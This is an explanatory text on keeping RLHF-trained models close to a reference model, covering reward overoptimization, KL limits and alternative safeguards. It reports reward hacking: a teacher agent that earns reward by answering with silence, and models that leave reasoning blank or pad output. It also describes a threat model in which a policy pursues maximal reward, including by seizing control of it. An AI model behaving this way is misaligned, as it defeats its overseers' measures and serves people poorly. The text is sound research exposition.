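OpenAI tested its own method, mostly with its own graders, so the check by outside reviewers matters. The reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, with the rest tied. The safety difference is small, and the reviewers had to judge the risk without knowing who had asked or what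 that person did next.

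## Keeping a trained language model close to its base model

Any automatic score, for helpfulness or for compliance, will be too high for some answers, and a model trained to score highly tends to produce those answers. Developers who train models from human feedback commonly guard against this with a KL penalty of the same form as in the Go and Diplomacy examples. Here the reference is an earlier version of the model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is often a base model that has already had some training on example answers.

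Training programs usually estimate the penalty token by token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 20% and the reference model gives it 5%, the penalty for that token is λ · ln 4, or about 1.4λ, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The reward model usually scores only the finished answer, so the policy receives small penalties along the way and one reward at the end.

The best argument for the penalty is that a reward model's scores are least reliable for answers unlike those it was trained on. The penalty keeps the policy near the reference, so its answers stay among those that the reward model can score reliably. This argument doesn't assume that improbable answers are harmful.

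### True reward rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy leaves that range. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which served as the true reward.

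They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 nats and keeping the best of 60,000 gives about 10. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

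d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n, and

d · (a − b · ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. By these formulas, the whole gain would disappear at four times the KL divergence of the peak for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

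They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if the longer answer was better in every training comparison, the reward model may keep raising its score as answers grow far longer than anyone wants.

These results support staying close to the reference, but they give weaker support to the penalty itself. In runs with the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits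 methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

How far a policy can usefully move depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise this ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons increase the useful budget by only about 2.3 nats. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true reward grew roughly as the formula predicts, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Both this work and Gao's used a model in place of people, so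 neither covers cases where people's judgements are mistaken.

### Close to the imitation but far from the people

A base model imitates people imperfectly. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy can be close to the base model, and the base model close to the people it imitates, without the policy being close to those people.

Their example amounts to three biased coins, where heads stands for a harmful act. The people's coin never lands heads, and the imitation's coin lands heads once in 200 tosses. The KL divergence of the people from the imitation is −ln 0.995, about 0.005 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. The policy's coin is identical to the imitation's, so its divergence from the imitation is zero. But the policy's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes commits a harmful act and they never do.

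The direction of the divergence explains this. Training penalizes an imitator heavily for giving a low probability to something people did, but hardly at all for leaving a little probability on something they never do. The imitator should leave some, because no number of examples without heads can prove that heads is impossible. Training for reward can then increase that probability. A policy that always produces heads has a divergence of ln 200, or 5.3 nats, from an imitator that produces heads once in 200 tosses, but its divergence from people who never produce heads is infinite, so no finite limit on that divergence would allow it.

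The main theorem by Cohen and colleagues concerns how much probability an ideal imitator leaves over in new situations. Like the burrito factory's system, this imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which gives shorter programs more weight. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any program that might explain the people's behaviour and add an instruction to start pursuing reward as soon as some event E happens.
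2. If E has never happened, the original program and the altered one have made identical predictions, so no data can favour the original.
3. Only the extra length counts against the altered program. If the addition takes Δ bits, the altered program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
4. This is true of every program, so at least about 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight predicts that people will pursue reward once E happens.

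A policy that waits for E and then pursues reward therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits in total, however long it runs. Δ is small when E and the reward are simple to describe, and "add up all future rewards" is a very simple description.

Suppose Δ is 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, which is more than most limits would allow for a single answer. But an agent that writes a million tokens with a limit of 0.01 nats per token is allowed 10,000 nats in total, about 14 times what the switch requires. More training data barely helps, because there is nearly always another simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after a huge amount of driving.

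The theorem proves that such a policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it. This result matters only if near-maximal reward is bad, for instance because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model.

### A teacher who says nothing

They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, to continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. A second model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. Mixtral also served as the reference for the teacher's lines.

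An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore capped the agent's total KL divergence at either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to give empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies and rewards. It used most of its budget early. Once the transcript contained several empty lines, Mixtral predicted more of them, so further silence used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't force the pattern every time, but it used nearly all its budget trying and had moderate success.

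GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often and the 20-nat agents gave them more often, even though the divergence per token was lower. Limiting the average divergence per token would therefore have been a poor safeguard.

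As in the Diplomacy example, 10 nats can make a 1 in 22,000 outcome certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they infer that the agent was further from people than from Mixtral, though they couldn't measure this. Mixtral may also have learned from worksheets and templates with blank lines for each speaker, in which case its prediction would be reasonable for those texts but not for real conversations. The harm was slight in any case, and the experiment didn't test whether policies that earn the most reward are usually simple. It does show that an agent can stay within a budget of 20 nats and still behave in a way that nobody would want from a teacher.

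### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

A policy can also get a high measured reward with almost no KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, so that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare.

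Suppose a base model produces a certain worthless output once in 100 million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of a million. A policy that produces it once in 10,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises the average measured reward by about 100. Its KL divergence from the base model is less than 0.001 nats, although its unnaturalness is 13.3 bits. People gain nothing, because 9,999 outputs in 10,000 are as before and the other is worthless. If the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, there is always a rarer output with a larger error, so the measured reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

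If the errors are light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in measured reward. If they are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets the true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues concede that the errors probably aren't independent in practice, and Gao's falling curves would be hard to explain if they were.

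Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, mainly by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have diverged from the base model by 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. So the failure they proved possible doesn't seem to affect these reward models, and a reward with an upper limit rules out the unbounded version. They think ordinary training is more likely to end with both high reward and high divergence than with the low-divergence policy in their proof.

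A system can return an unsafe answer if its safety filter wrongly passes the answer and its reward model overrates it. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that draw many answers, discard those a filter flags as unsafe and return the one with the highest reward. If 1% of draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and score higher than every safe answer, the system returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% with 500.

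Wachi and colleagues show that staying close to a reference helps here if closeness is measured differently. Their measure, C, is the average, over the policy's outputs, of each output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, so large ratios affect C much more. In the example of the million-point error, the KL divergence is nearly zero, but C is about 2, compared with 1 for a policy identical to the reference.

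If a share κ of the answers that pass the filter are unsafe, the policy's share of unsafe answers differs from κ by at most √((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ)). If κ is 1% and C is 2, at most about 11% of the policy's answers are unsafe, however many answers it draws. But a policy identical to the reference still gives unsafe answers 1% of the time. Wachi and colleagues write that this kind of control limits how much unsafe answers are amplified but can't remove those that the filter let through.

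### Training without the penalty

Developers who train models to reason have often had the opposite problem, a penalty that prevents useful change. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may move far from where it started. The recipe also uses verifiable rewards instead of a reward model, which removes much of the original reason for a penalty.

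A model trained with DAPO scored 50% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, up from 30% with the standard method the researchers started from. The published breakdown doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the penalty, but it does include a related change. The standard method lets one update raise a token's probability by at most 20%, so a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise almost to certainty. DAPO raised the limit to 28% to give rare tokens more room, which added two points to the score. This limit applies to each update, so many updates can still move the model far from its base.

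*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares training with and without the penalty. With a penalty weight of only 0.001, the model moved back toward the reference during the second stage of training until its divergence was close to zero, and its AIME score stopped improving. Its developers set the weight to zero for the models they released. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce an early reasoning model, lists five other recipes without the penalty, including DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Open-Reasoner-Zero's developers had found that the penalty kept answers from growing longer. But the survey also lists two recipes, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, whose developers kept the penalty and still reported substantial improvements.

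*UloRL* (2025), a training recipe for very long outputs, follows DAPO in leaving out the penalty, and so does the default training method in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026).

Other comparisons favour keeping some penalty, or find that it makes little difference:

- In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it from the training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model changed the results only slightly.
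- In *APO* (2025), a model that handles images and text learned to reason faster without the penalty, but its performance later declined. The model with the penalty did better on general tests, which suggests that the other had forgotten things it once knew.
- In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing the penalty easily led to a collapse in training, and a weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it.

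*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training. This makes training more stable without holding the model near its starting point. It is a much weaker safeguard than a fixed reference, because after several replacements the reference has itself been shaped by the reward, and staying close to it no longer limits how far the model can move from the base model.

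These studies measured test scores and the stability of training, so they don't show whether dropping the penalty makes a model more harmful. A rule that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model, but a model can still get around it. In the visual-spatial project, the model sometimes left its reasoning section blank while keeping the required format. When the researchers added a reward for length, it sometimes padded its output with extra formatting marks instead of reasoning. The mathematical results suggest that the penalty is easiest to drop when a rule checks the answer, but such a rule doesn't check how the model treats people in conversation.

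### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the base model with a different imitator as the reference. This imitator keeps only the most credible explanations of people's behaviour, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations gives it. Suppose two explanations remain. One predicts that the person will wait 70% of the time and reply 30%, while the other predicts 90% and 10%. The imitator then waits 70% of the time and replies 10% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, it asks a person to act.

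If the true explanation is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do, so any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the people. This fixes the coin example, because heads now has a probability of zero and no finite budget allows it. Requests for help also become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

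The imitator detects uncertainty about what people would do, not danger. It could ask for help with a new proof as readily as with a new poison, and the person who answers has to tell them apart. The method also assumes that the people being imitated never do the harmful thing themselves, but an imitator of Diplomacy players could learn with complete confidence that they lie.

Nobody has tested the proposal, because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also expect any such limit to hold back a system that could otherwise far surpass people.

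### Setting the limit from observed losses

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy that already has an acceptable rate of failure and use its record to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. They cap the new policy, so that the probability of each action is proportional to

min{ new policy's probability, β · safe policy's probability }.

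A small β keeps the capped policy close to the safe policy, and a large one leaves the new policy almost unchanged. To choose β, the method weights each loss observed under the safe policy by how much more or less probable the capped policy makes the action that led to it. It adds an allowance for the next case, using the worst possible loss. It then raises β step by step and stops before the estimated loss exceeds the user's tolerance.

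Suppose the safe policy failed in 20 of 1,000 recorded cases, the tolerance is 5%, and the capped policy makes some actions up to ten times as probable. Taylor's bound would allow a failure rate of up to 20%. If the capped policy makes the 20 failures no more probable than before, the new estimate is (20 + 10)/1,010, or about 3%, and the cap is acceptable. If it makes all 20 failures ten times as probable, the estimate is about 21%, and the method chooses a lower cap. (Both figures assume that the average weight of the recorded cases stays at 1.)

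Unlike a plain limit on divergence, this method uses information about harm. It uses the record of losses to evaluate departures, so it can allow a large one that seems safe and reject a smaller one that doesn't. But it sets only one cap, so it treats a good action and a bad one alike if both have become more probable by the same factor.

The number of recorded cases also limits how high the cap can be set. With 1,000 recorded cases, no failures and a tolerance of 5%, the same arithmetic allows a largest ratio of only about 53. To be sure of playing move 37, a program would have to make a 1-in-10,000 action certain, which would take about 190,000 recorded cases.

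Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a simulated problem that resembles the design of biological molecules. Without a cap, more than 80% of the proposed sequences soon broke the constraints. The cap limited that share, and with tolerances above 60% the search found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. A tolerance that high is reasonable when a failure wastes only one simulation.

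The method assumes that the safe policy's average loss is within the tolerance, that someone can observe the losses and that future cases resemble past ones. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average loss, and it allows an extra margin that depends on how much the choice of cap would change if one recorded case were different. A medical assistant with a tolerance of 5% could meet it while giving harmful advice to every patient with a particular condition, if those patients made up no more than 5% of the total and everyone else got good advice.
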